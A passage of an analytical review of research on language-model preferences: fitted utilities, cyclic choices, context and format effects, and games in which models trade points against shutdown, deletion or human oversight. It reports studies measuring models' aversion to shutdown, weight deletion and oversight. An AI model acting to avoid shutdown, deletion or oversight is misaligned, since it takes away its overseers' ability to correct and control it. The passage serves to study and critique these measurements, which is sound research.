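- They changed the temperature and the number of answers per pair.

The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, and above 0.99 across temperatures, but the published correlations cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Strongly correlated versions can also rank many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If utilities follow a bell curve, this happens for about 10 per cent of pairs at a correlation of 0.95, and for 4 to 5 per cent at 0.99. Most of these reversals would involve outcomes with similar utilities, so the checks are good evidence that a model's broad ranking is stable but weaker evidence about close choices. Some of the study's best-known results depend on finer comparisons, including the finding that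 GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That exchange rate may also change with context.

### What could produce a good fit

A good fit shows that the model's choices follow a consistent order, but not what produces that order. Suppose a program counted pleasant and unpleasant words and picked the outcome with the better score. Its choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function would predict them almost perfectly. It would also pass most of the robustness checks, because translation, typing errors and new labels don't change the tone of an outcome. A program that picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would be just as transitive, but its choices would change when the outcomes were translated. The random baseline rules out neither program, since both are perfectly consistent.

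The lottery results are probably the best reply. We wouldn't expect a program that only counted pleasant words to value a half chance of $100 midway between $100 and nothing. *Utility Engineering* also reports that models valued intermediate steps, such as working hard, in line with their usual results. When the researchers assumed unrealistic consequences, with hard work making promotion less likely, the match disappeared. Tone could explain part of this, but a cue that explained all of it would have to be quite sophisticated.

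Mazeika and colleagues could also reply that utility only describes choices, so if a model chooses by tone, it values tone. That is consistent, but it makes the utilities much less useful for predicting behaviour. A model that favours pleasant descriptions may have no preference between the same outcomes when nobody describes them. The title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests the same concern, that the preferences a model shows in a questionnaire may not motivate what it does elsewhere.

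It is also unclear whose preferences the utilities describe. In another part of the study, Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So the same weights can produce very different rankings, depending on the character the model plays. The ranking measured without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character that developers train the model to play. That ranking still matters because users mostly deal with the assistant, but it may change when the model plays another role.

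A ranking can be coherent without being hard to change. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of simulated citizens. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They present this as a way to correct undesirable values, but it also means that two rounds of training on a modest set of examples can substantially change a model's preferences.

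### Is the rest just noise?

The Thurstonian model treats every departure from the ranking as noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open models. The models compared jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set.

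The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so prompt effects weren't the whole cause. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

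Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

A > B > C

B > C > A

C > A > B

A then beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. The combined choices are circular even though no single ranking is. To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings. In most cases, the mixture predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

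The stability of a model's preferences depends partly on how many rankings it has. A model that chooses A 80 per cent of the time may have one ranking with some noise, or it may switch between two firm rankings that disagree about A. If it switches, its answers to related questions could all change together.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply. Thurstone's model guarantees strong stochastic transitivity only if every outcome has the same variance, and their version allows the variances to differ. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1.5, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then x beats y 57 per cent of the time and y beats z 92 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 69 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 92 per cent, yet a single ranking with independent noise produced all three. Chawla and colleagues test only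 against models in which the noise has the same distribution for every outcome, so their result doesn't rule out a single ranking with noise that differs between outcomes.

But unequal variances can't explain a true cycle. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances. So the choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman can't come from one ranking unless sampling error reversed a result.

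Mazeika and colleagues could also point to scale, since the seven models have at most 35 billion parameters. The evidence on scale is mixed. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. But Gemma 4 31B needed about three for jokes, and Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three for the car dilemmas.

Finding several rankings in a model's choices doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several sets of values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B place Denver third in size among the 50 cities, while the most common one places it 41st, presumably because the model is confused about Denver's size. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise, which affects several comparisons at once, could look like a mixture of rankings.

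### Threats in a game for points

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Mazeika and colleagues. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earns that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brings a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a risk of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 also brings free time. The penalty or reward ranges in intensity from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

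Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six scenarios. Mikaelson and colleagues sorted all 48 by the size and shape of the effect. They classed one as adaptive, with a large and gradual change, and four as threshold-based, with a sharp switch. They consider only these five (10.4 per cent) coherent. They called the trade-off weak in 17 combinations and found none in the remaining 26.

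The low figure depends heavily on the paper's definition of coherence. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the choice rate didn't vary across the intensity levels. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, had a constant choice rate in all six scenarios. The prompt told the model to maximise points, and a model that put points above everything else would behave this way. Such a model makes no trade-offs, but its preference isn't incoherent.

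Many of the "weak" trade-offs are also large. In 11 of the 17, the choice rate changed by more than 70 percentage points between its highest and lowest values. GPT-4o's response to the risk of deletion covered the full range from 0 to 100 per cent, but still counted as weak because the rate changed irregularly. For a trade-off to count as coherent, the choice rate must never move in the wrong direction from one level to the next. With 50 answers per level, chance makes that hard. If the true rate falls from 50 to 45 per cent between two levels, the observed rate will rise instead about 27 per cent of the time. Mikaelson and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

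Mazeika and colleagues could therefore accept most of these data and reject the 10 per cent figure. The differences between scenarios would be harder for them to explain. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 as soon as there was any risk of deletion, but its choices didn't change with the length of a shutdown. A single utility function can fit this if it puts great weight on deletion and almost none on shutdown, but that combination seems odd. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that safety training created separate reactions to particular threats.

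Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid penalties only to keep earning points. If so, telling a model that this is the last round should weaken its aversion. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, and GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at a lower intensity, 3.8 instead of 7.3. GPT-5's reaction to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the idea. But the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected only 10 answers per level this time, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance just as well.

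Researchers could test the two studies against each other by fitting utilities to forced choices between points and shutdowns of various lengths, then checking whether those utilities predict where the same model switches in the game. If they do, that would suggest both methods measure one set of preferences. Otherwise, the fitted utilities would describe little more than how a model answers a questionnaire.

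### Choosing between tasks

In a small experiment in 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks. Ten of the twelve tasks came from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, where five were among that model's favourites and five among its least favourite. The other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. The models answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with doing nothing set at zero.

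Both models rated the same tasks above and below zero in both formats, but the size of the ratings differed considerably, which suggests that strength of preference depends on how the model has to answer. Both models also often refused to choose between two disliked tasks in free text, which made those ratings less precise. The difference in size matters for the lottery tests and exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, because they depend on the distances between utilities. It need not undermine the ranking, because any rescaling that keeps the order represents the same choices between outcomes that are certain.

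The agreement above and below zero is also less impressive than it looks. The disliked tasks included designing a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants, while the favourites included writing a poem and inventing a deep-sea creature. Almost any model with safety training would separate the two groups.

The experiment also tested whether preferences add up, by offering sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings, though far from perfectly. Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks. If ratings added up, two tasks that are each better than nothing would also be better than nothing together. The simplest explanation is that utilities don't have to add up. Someone can enjoy writing one poem and still prefer a rest to writing two.

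## The same outcomes asked about in five formats

*Utility Engineering* and *Beyond Mimicry* came to nearly opposite conclusions, but they also used different models, outcomes and elicitation formats, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied only the format. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. Each model went through all 15 outcomes five times in each of five formats:

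- Forced choice: the model picks one of two outcomes, in the wording of *Utility Engineering*.
- Self-prediction: the model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to pick.
- Numerical ramp: the model plays the points game from *Beyond Mimicry*, where one option carries a cost that rises in numbered steps.
- Verbal ramp: the model plays a similar game, with words instead of numbers for the size of the cost.
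- Exchange rate: the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

The first two formats give fitted utilities, the ramps give the level at which the model stops taking the points, and the last gives a rate. These units aren't comparable, so Hung rescaled each model's scores in each format to the same average and spread.

### Dividing up the variance

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. Older test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains that generalisability theory divides the variance of the scores among several sources, so researchers can work out what would make a measurement more reliable.

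Suppose that models P and Q score two outcomes, human oversight and free time, in two formats. In both formats, P gives oversight +1 and free time −1, and Q does the reverse. The models differ in the same way in both formats, so the variance comes from the combination of model and outcome. Now suppose that P and Q swap scores in the second format. They differ as much as before within each format, but each model's average score for each outcome is now zero. This variance comes from the combination of model, format and outcome.

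Hung's data contain both kinds of variance, along with three others:

| Source | What it means for an outcome's score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models score it high in all formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Format and outcome | All models score it higher in one format than in another | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | One model scores it higher than other models do, in all formats | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
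| Model, format and outcome | One model scores it higher than other models do, but only in some formats | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeats | The score changes when the same model gets the same questions again | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The headline result uses only the third and fourth sources, because the first two are the same for every model and the last is noise:

format-dependent share = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

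So 87.6 per cent of the variance between models depends on the format, and the remaining 12.4 per cent would stay the same if the format changed. In the example with two models, P would have a stable score of 0.35 on oversight, plus or minus 0.94 depending on the format. P would score 1.29 in one format and −0.59 in the other, while Q would score −1.29 and 0.59. P favours oversight more than Q does, but the second format would show Q favouring it more.

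Some of the 87.6 per cent comes from imprecise scoring. To estimate how much, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model answered in all five formats from one fixed set of preferences. The format-dependent share of the variance should then be zero, but it averaged 27.8 per cent and was below 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulations. The real result is higher than all 200 simulated ones, so imprecise scoring can't explain all of it. Hung had committed in advance to claiming only the part above 36.5 per cent, which is about half of the variance (87.6 − 36.5 = 51.1 per cent).

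The floor depends on how much the simulated models differ from each other, because scoring errors of a given size make up a larger share of the variance when the models are nearly alike. If the real models are more alike than the simulated ones, the floor of 0.365 is too low.

### How many formats would be enough

The generalisability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well the measured differences between models would hold up with a new set of formats. Averaging over more formats and repeats shrinks the error:

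coefficient = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/formats + 0.3279/(formats × repeats))

With five formats and five repeats, this is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. Roughly speaking, if someone repeated the study with five other formats, the new differences between models would correlate at 0.35 with the old ones.

Solving the formula for the number of formats, with repeats still at five, gives:

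formats needed = 9.39 × coefficient / (1 − coefficient)

Here 9.39 is the error variance that one format adds (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) divided by 0.0279. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80, the usual standard for decisions about individual cases, takes 9.39 × 4 = 37.5 formats, which rounds up to 38. Reaching 0.90 takes 9.39 × 9 = 84.5, which rounds up to 85.

Extra repeats help much less than extra formats. Going from five repeats to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while going from five formats to ten raises it to 0.516. With a single format, even unlimited repeats can't raise it above 0.124. Hung gives a lower figure, 0.051, for studies that use one format. But that figure assumes a single repeat, and most of the published studies asked their questions many times.

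The estimate of 38 formats is very uncertain. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.348 runs from about 0.04 to 0.58. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take 15 formats at the top of that range and several hundred at the bottom.

The formula also assumes that the five formats are independent samples from a large pool of possible formats, but they clearly aren't. Averaged over the models, the scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. Hung effectively had about three kinds of format, and another variant of forced choice would add very little.

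Different kinds of format barely agreed. Forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung wrote the wording for the favourable half of the verbal ramp for this study and can't completely rule out that its scale runs backwards, but reversing it would still leave the correlation of 0.01 with the numerical ramp. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the model is told in both ramps to collect as many points as possible, so it may accept a shutdown that it would reject in a forced choice.

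### What the coefficient leaves out

Strictly, 0.348 is the reliability of the differences between models, though Hung describes it as the reliability of a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes. It excludes the preferences that all the models share, which are substantial. The outcome variance, which reflects these shared preferences, is 0.1883, almost seven times the stable variance between models.

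For someone who wants to know which outcomes a model favours, whether or not other models agree, the shared preferences belong in the signal. The variance for format and outcome then belongs in the error. With these changes, the same data give:

coefficient = 0.2162 / (0.2162 + 0.5087/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

A coefficient of 0.80 would then take 11 formats instead of 38, which seems much more manageable but is still more than anyone has used.

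Rocha and colleagues stress that reliability depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to. If a researcher only cared about Hung's five formats and planned to reuse them, the differences between models in each format would also count as signal, and the coefficient would be 0.84. The models' average scores are therefore fairly repeatable with these formats, though they would change with others.

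A coefficient can also be low because the things being compared are alike. Zhu (2026) showed this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* by simulating a language model that grades short answers. With the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72 per cent, a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The five models in Hung's main analysis were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. The formats might distinguish models that disagreed more.

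### Human oversight and weight deletion

The coefficient varied a lot between outcomes. Human oversight had the highest, at 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. The coefficient was zero for four outcomes: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations.

A score of zero could mean that the models all share the same firm view, rather than that they are indifferent, because there would then be no differences to detect. This seems unlikely for weight deletion. The models differed considerably within each format, but the differences changed from one format to the next, with a variance of 0.683, the largest of any outcome. The coefficient for running as several parallel copies was also low (0.255), but the models hardly differed on that outcome in any format.

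Each of these coefficients is based on only five models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied the same theory to safety tests, also used five models and got a coefficient of 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The coefficient for human oversight is the highest of 15 noisy estimates, so its true value is probably somewhat lower.

Some of these outcomes, including weight deletion and memory, have practical consequences. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of retired models and to ask each model about its preferences before retiring it. If Hung is right, the models' answers will depend heavily on how Anthropic asks.

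### Missing models and rescaled scores

Hung did the study alone in a research sprint and published it as a preprint. The main run took 102 minutes. Each format had only one basic wording, so we can't separate the effect of a format from the effect of its wording.

The analysis needs a score in every cell, so it leaves out three of the eight models: Hermes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B. Hermes, a variant of Llama, gave usable answers only 37.1 per cent of the time and often ran into the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers 63.3 per cent of the time, refused 18.4 per cent of the questions, and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. The results therefore apply only to the five models that gave usable answers in every cell, and a model that refuses to give an exchange rate for shutdown may have firmer preferences than one that gives a rate.

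Another drawback of rescaling the scores is that it gives models with very weak and very strong preferences the same spread, so small random differences can look large. Gemini, which stayed in the analysis, gave "zero" as its answer to 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions, and rescaling magnified the remaining variation. However, the main result doesn't depend on this format or on any one model. The format-dependent share stayed between 0.813 and 0.934 when Hung removed each format in turn, and between 0.784 and 0.925 when Hung removed each model in turn.

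### Letting the model say "it depends"

All five formats require a definite answer, so a model with no preference may answer based on cues that change with the format. Mahajan and colleagues tested what happens when a model can decline to choose.

They compared stated and revealed preferences among 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. For stated preferences, the model compared two values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, it chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values in each set and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this in three ways:

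| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The gap between models' stated preferences and their choices can therefore look large, small or complete, depending on which answers are available. The increase to 0.7 is the most informative result. Excluding neutral answers before the ranking leaves only the comparisons in which the model preferred one option, and these predict its choices in the dilemmas much better than the full set does. This suggests that models have some firm preferences among many weak ones.

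The drop in the third row doesn't show that firm preferences disappear in concrete situations, because many models chose "equal" or "depends" in most dilemmas, which left few choices to rank their values by. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model just below that limit would have only about 30 dilemmas left for ranking 16 values. A moderately negative correlation also means little, because two unrelated rankings of 16 values will have a correlation above 0.26 or below −0.26 about a third of the time.

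It is also unclear whether "depends" means that the model has no preference. It may be the safest answer to a hard question, and a model that works as an agent will often have to choose one of the options.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. This helped a few models, but many, including all the Claude models, became less consistent with their own ranking. This may be because the instructions ranked all 16 values, even though the model had declined to make many of the comparisons behind that ranking.

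### Ratings, choices and free answers

Hung's outcomes concern the model itself, and Mahajan and colleagues' values are abstract. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used 5,144 concrete situations, from personal problems to decisions about deploying AI. It tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. The model first rated possible responses one at a time by how close they were to its own thoughts. It then chose between pairs of the same responses, in both orders, and also wrote its own answer.

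The main behavioural test was whether a model chose the response it had rated higher. Ten configurations passed, seven failed and 18 lacked usable inputs. Among the ten that passed, the median rate of choosing the higher-rated response was about 73 per cent, with ties counted as half. Qwen3.6 27B had the highest rate, at 86 per cent.

All seven configurations that failed chose the higher-rated response more often than chance in each of the four collections of situations, so the models don't seem to be contradicting themselves. But passing also required valid answers to at least 80 per cent of the questions in every collection, and most of the seven clearly fell short of that. Of the 18 configurations without usable inputs, 14 were base models, which often can't keep to an answer format. Chetvergov and colleagues rightly count these as missing, not inconsistent.

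Free answers matched the other formats less well. An automated scorer estimated which of ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, each response expressed. Across configurations, the median correlation between value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but 0.43 for ratings and free answers and 0.50 for choices and free answers. The scorer may account for part of this drop, because it detected no value in almost half of the free answers. No configuration had enough scorable text to pass this test.

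In one situation about divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. It then chose a different response in every paired comparison, and when it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a lawyer wasn't among the options it had rated highly, but averaging them would produce a set of values that matches none of the three.

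When Chetvergov and colleagues let models choose between their own earlier answer and the prepared responses, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to choosing their own answer about 90 per cent of the time if the order of the options never affects the choice. The models may have a stable preference for what their answers recommend, they may just prefer their own style, or their answers may be better than the alternatives.

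Ratings and choices probably agree better here than Hung's formats do for two reasons. In both, the model answers almost the same question about which response is closest to its own view, and neither gives it points for ignoring that view. The test also counts preferences that all models share, such as disliking an obviously bad response, whereas Hung's headline figure excludes them.

### Poor formats or little to measure

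Results may differ between formats either because a model has a stable preference that some formats measure badly, or because it has no preference until someone asks and each format produces its own.

In research on people, different ways of measuring the same preference often disagree, which makes it hard to choose between them. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures of people's willingness to take risks. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, and between different kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and lottery tasks, it was about 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these correlations, so noisy measures weren't the main cause. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, people's preferences were stable in fewer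 than half of the comparisons between four methods.

People's answers to questionnaires about risk are fairly stable over time, so the questionnaires seem to measure something, even if lottery tasks measure something else. The same could be true of language models. Weak agreement between a model's answers in a forced choice and a points game is evidence against a single preference behind both, but each format could still measure a stable disposition of its own.

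A useful test would be to train a model to have a known preference and measure that preference in all five formats. If some formats failed to detect it, that would favour the first reading. If all five detected it, that would show the formats can give matching results, and their disagreement about weight deletion would more likely mean that ordinary models have no settled view on it. The high coefficient for human oversight is already slight evidence for this.

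Researchers could also add a neutral option to every format. If the second reading is right, the formats should disagree mainly about the outcomes where models choose the neutral option. If they disagreed just as much about outcomes where models take a side, a lack of preferences would be a poor explanation. In Mahajan and colleagues' second comparison, removing the neutral answers improved the match, which favours the idea that many preferences are weak. But that comparison involved only two formats, and nobody has yet run this test on Hung's outcomes.

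## Choices made while writing, advising and working

Most people who use a language model ask it for a school essay, advice or a solution to a problem, and never ask about its preferences. The model makes choices as it does these tasks, and a preference measured with direct questions helps to predict those choices only if it carries over to the task. In 2026, Trhlik and colleagues tested this with writing tasks, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it with advice and problem-solving.

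### The same question inside an article or a vlog

Trhlik and colleagues put the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the neutral context, the model only compares two options. In the other four, it is writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). One line above the options names the task, and another below them is an instruction to carry it out and state which option the model prefers. The model can write a few hundred words before it chooses.

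The first experiment covers 15 countries and six traits. Four traits are matters of taste, such as "better vibes". The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. The 15 countries make 105 pairs, and each model was asked about every pair 20 times in each order for every trait and context, for a total of 126,000 answers per model. A second experiment, about outcomes such as saved lives and debts, brings the total for all five models to more than 1.2 million answers.

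Five contexts can be paired in ten ways, so five models and six traits give 300 comparisons between contexts. The model's choices differed significantly in 111 of them, or 37 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

The comparisons aren't independent, because each context appears in four of the ten pairs. If only the vlog script changed a model's answers, four of the ten comparisons would be significant. One unusual context per model and trait could therefore produce a figure close to 37 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B's answers about "better vibes" partly fit this pattern. The vlog script differed from all four other contexts, while only two of the other six comparisons were significant.

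However, the test can miss changes because it adds up the shifts across all 105 pairs of countries, and shifts in opposite directions may cancel out. In a second test, based on each country's rank, 76.7 per cent of the combinations of country and trait had ranks that differed between at least two contexts. That figure is higher partly because each combination had ten chances to show a difference.

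Neither percentage measures how large the changes were. On matters of taste, a new context moved a country by about one place on average, and six at most, in Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of 15. Rewording the prompt moved a country by an average of 0.36 places across all six traits. Context clearly had the larger effect, but rankings from different contexts were still similar, with an average correlation of 0.92.

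The rewording was also mild. Trhlik and colleagues changed only the two lines that set the task, for example from "writing" a Reddit post to "composing" one, and tried one alternative version on one model. This shows that the choice of verb hardly matters, but rewording the question itself might have had a larger effect. The differences between contexts persisted at four lower temperatures and with the new wording, which gave 31 significant comparisons out of 60, compared with 22 for the original wording.

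### Northern bias and the 97 per cent figure

The country questions come from *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), an earlier audit that asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions, such as whether Germany or Brazil is safer. It concluded that a bias towards rich, Western places is an intrinsic feature of generative AI.

Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers were 97 per cent consistent when they repeated the same query, but Trhlik and colleagues give this as the figure for swapping the two options. Kerche and colleagues also asked every question in both orders. They classed about 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries as either refusals or ties (different winners in the two orders), so about 84 per cent had the same winner in both orders. This is close to the roughly 80 per cent of trials in which Trhlik and colleagues' models gave consistent answers.

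The 97 per cent figure is compatible with large context effects, since repeating a question leaves the context unchanged. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini, so we don't know whether its ranking would change in a news article or a vlog script. They therefore go too far when they say that the earlier claim of structural bias does "not survive context variation intact". Their results do show that the claim doesn't apply to every model.

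The measure of bias is the average rank of the eight countries from the Global South minus the average rank of the seven from the Global North. This gap is at most 7.5, when every northern country ranks above every southern one. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 2.68 in the neutral context and 0.67 in the vlog script. Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall. But compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured the North more when asked plainly and the South more in the vlog script. An auditor who asks only plain questions will therefore tend to find more northern bias than the models' other writing contains.

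On democracy and life expectancy, Llama 3.3 70B's gap was 7.5 in every context. This is the maximum, and the gap can stay there even when answers change within the North or within the South. Some did change, since 5 of the model's 20 comparisons on these two traits were significant. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 of 20 were significant, including 6 of 10 on life expectancy. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on the kind of text that mentions it, so some of these answers must be wrong. Most of the changes presumably involve countries with similar figures.

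### Outcomes and exchange rates

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues took 50 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, including a nuclear war, a cure for Alzheimer's disease, various debts and the model's own shutdown. They compared every pair and fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each context.

The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. If utilities follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of pairs would still be in the opposite order between two contexts. On average across the models, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

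Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where objective standards are weakest, as with human life, animal welfare and self-preservation. A simpler explanation may be how far apart in value the outcomes are. World events, the most stable category, include both nuclear war and the Alzheimer's cure, and a writing task is unlikely to reverse the order of those two. The outcomes about human life include preventing one death in Europe and preventing one in South Asia, and those about animals include saving 100 cats and saving 100 dogs. Outcomes this close in value can easily change places, whatever they are about. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled the categories unevenly but don't draw this conclusion from it.

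The evidence that self-preservation preferences shift between contexts is especially weak. The category has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. The largest change was in Mistral Small 4, where the lowest correlation between two contexts was 0.4. Moving one of the four outcomes by two places is enough to produce that correlation. In the full ranking of 50, the self-preservation outcomes moved about as much as the average outcome did.

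Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. For example, if saving 100 dogs had twice the utility of saving 100 bees in a school essay, five times the utility in a Reddit post, and something in between in the other contexts, the result would be 2.5. The median, averaged over the five models, was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

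This measure probably overstates the effect of context. Every fit has some random error, and comparing the extremes of five contexts picks out the largest errors. The rewording and temperature tests covered only the country questions, so we can't tell how much the ratios would vary between repeated runs in one context. The ratios are also very sensitive when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, the value assigned to "no change". Comparing contexts two at a time gives a smaller typical change, a factor of 1.55.

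In one respect, though, the published figures may be too low. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of saving a life by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, and the ratio varied by a factor of about 1.9. They say that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. It could change by much more, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose that $10,000 has a utility of 2, $1 million has 3 and $100 million has 4. If the utility of saving a life doubles from 2 to 4, the equivalent sum rises from $10,000 to $100 million.

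Some changes are easier to interpret without ratios. One of the outcomes is preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who asked only plain questions would conclude that the model always puts the human life first.

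### The model's preference or the narrator's

A model that chooses differently in a vlog script may have a preference that depends on the task, or it may have the same preference and be writing what suits a vlog. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because these don't tell the model to be someone else, as an instruction to play a character would. But they say the vlog script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it, so the country that "I" prefer in the script may well be the user's choice rather than the model's.

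It fits this reading that all five models moved towards the South in vlog scripts, even though their developers are in the United States, France and China. The models may have learned the same conventions of the genre. Trhlik and colleagues suggest instead that different contexts activate different values, which the models picked up from different parts of their training text. The two explanations are hard to separate because text from Reddit reflects both what people there value and how they like to write.

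When writing Reddit posts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money and a crash in the American housing market unusually high. The task seems unlikely to have made the model prefer debt. It was more likely writing the kind of contrarian post that does well on Reddit, but the fitted utilities can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The preferences models express in the neutral context may also depend on that context. Trhlik and colleagues found that the models' reasoning there was formal, much like an essay, and contained more hedging than in any other context. The assistant that answers a plain question may be one more narrator, so its answers are not necessarily closer to the model's real preferences than those given in other contexts.

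Whether a model's preference has changed or only its voice matters little to someone reading a news article, because the article is biased either way. It matters more when the model acts. If a model praises Brazil in a travel script and then has to choose a destination for the user, a change in preference should affect both the script and the choice, whereas a change of voice should affect only the script. Researchers could test this by asking for the script and then the decision. They would also need a version in which the model can't see the script when it decides, since it may choose Brazil just because it has already praised it.

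A model's choices may also depend on who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report from April 2026, as early evidence that a model's choices between two options shift substantially with who asks and how. They say the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare. The result is ambiguous in the same way, because a model may adapt its answer to the person without changing what it favours.

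### Short answers and long ones

*Utility Engineering* and *The silicon gaze* asked for an immediate choice, whereas Trhlik and colleagues' models wrote a few hundred words first. The length of the answer might therefore explain the context effects. To check, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 20 tokens and no reasoning.

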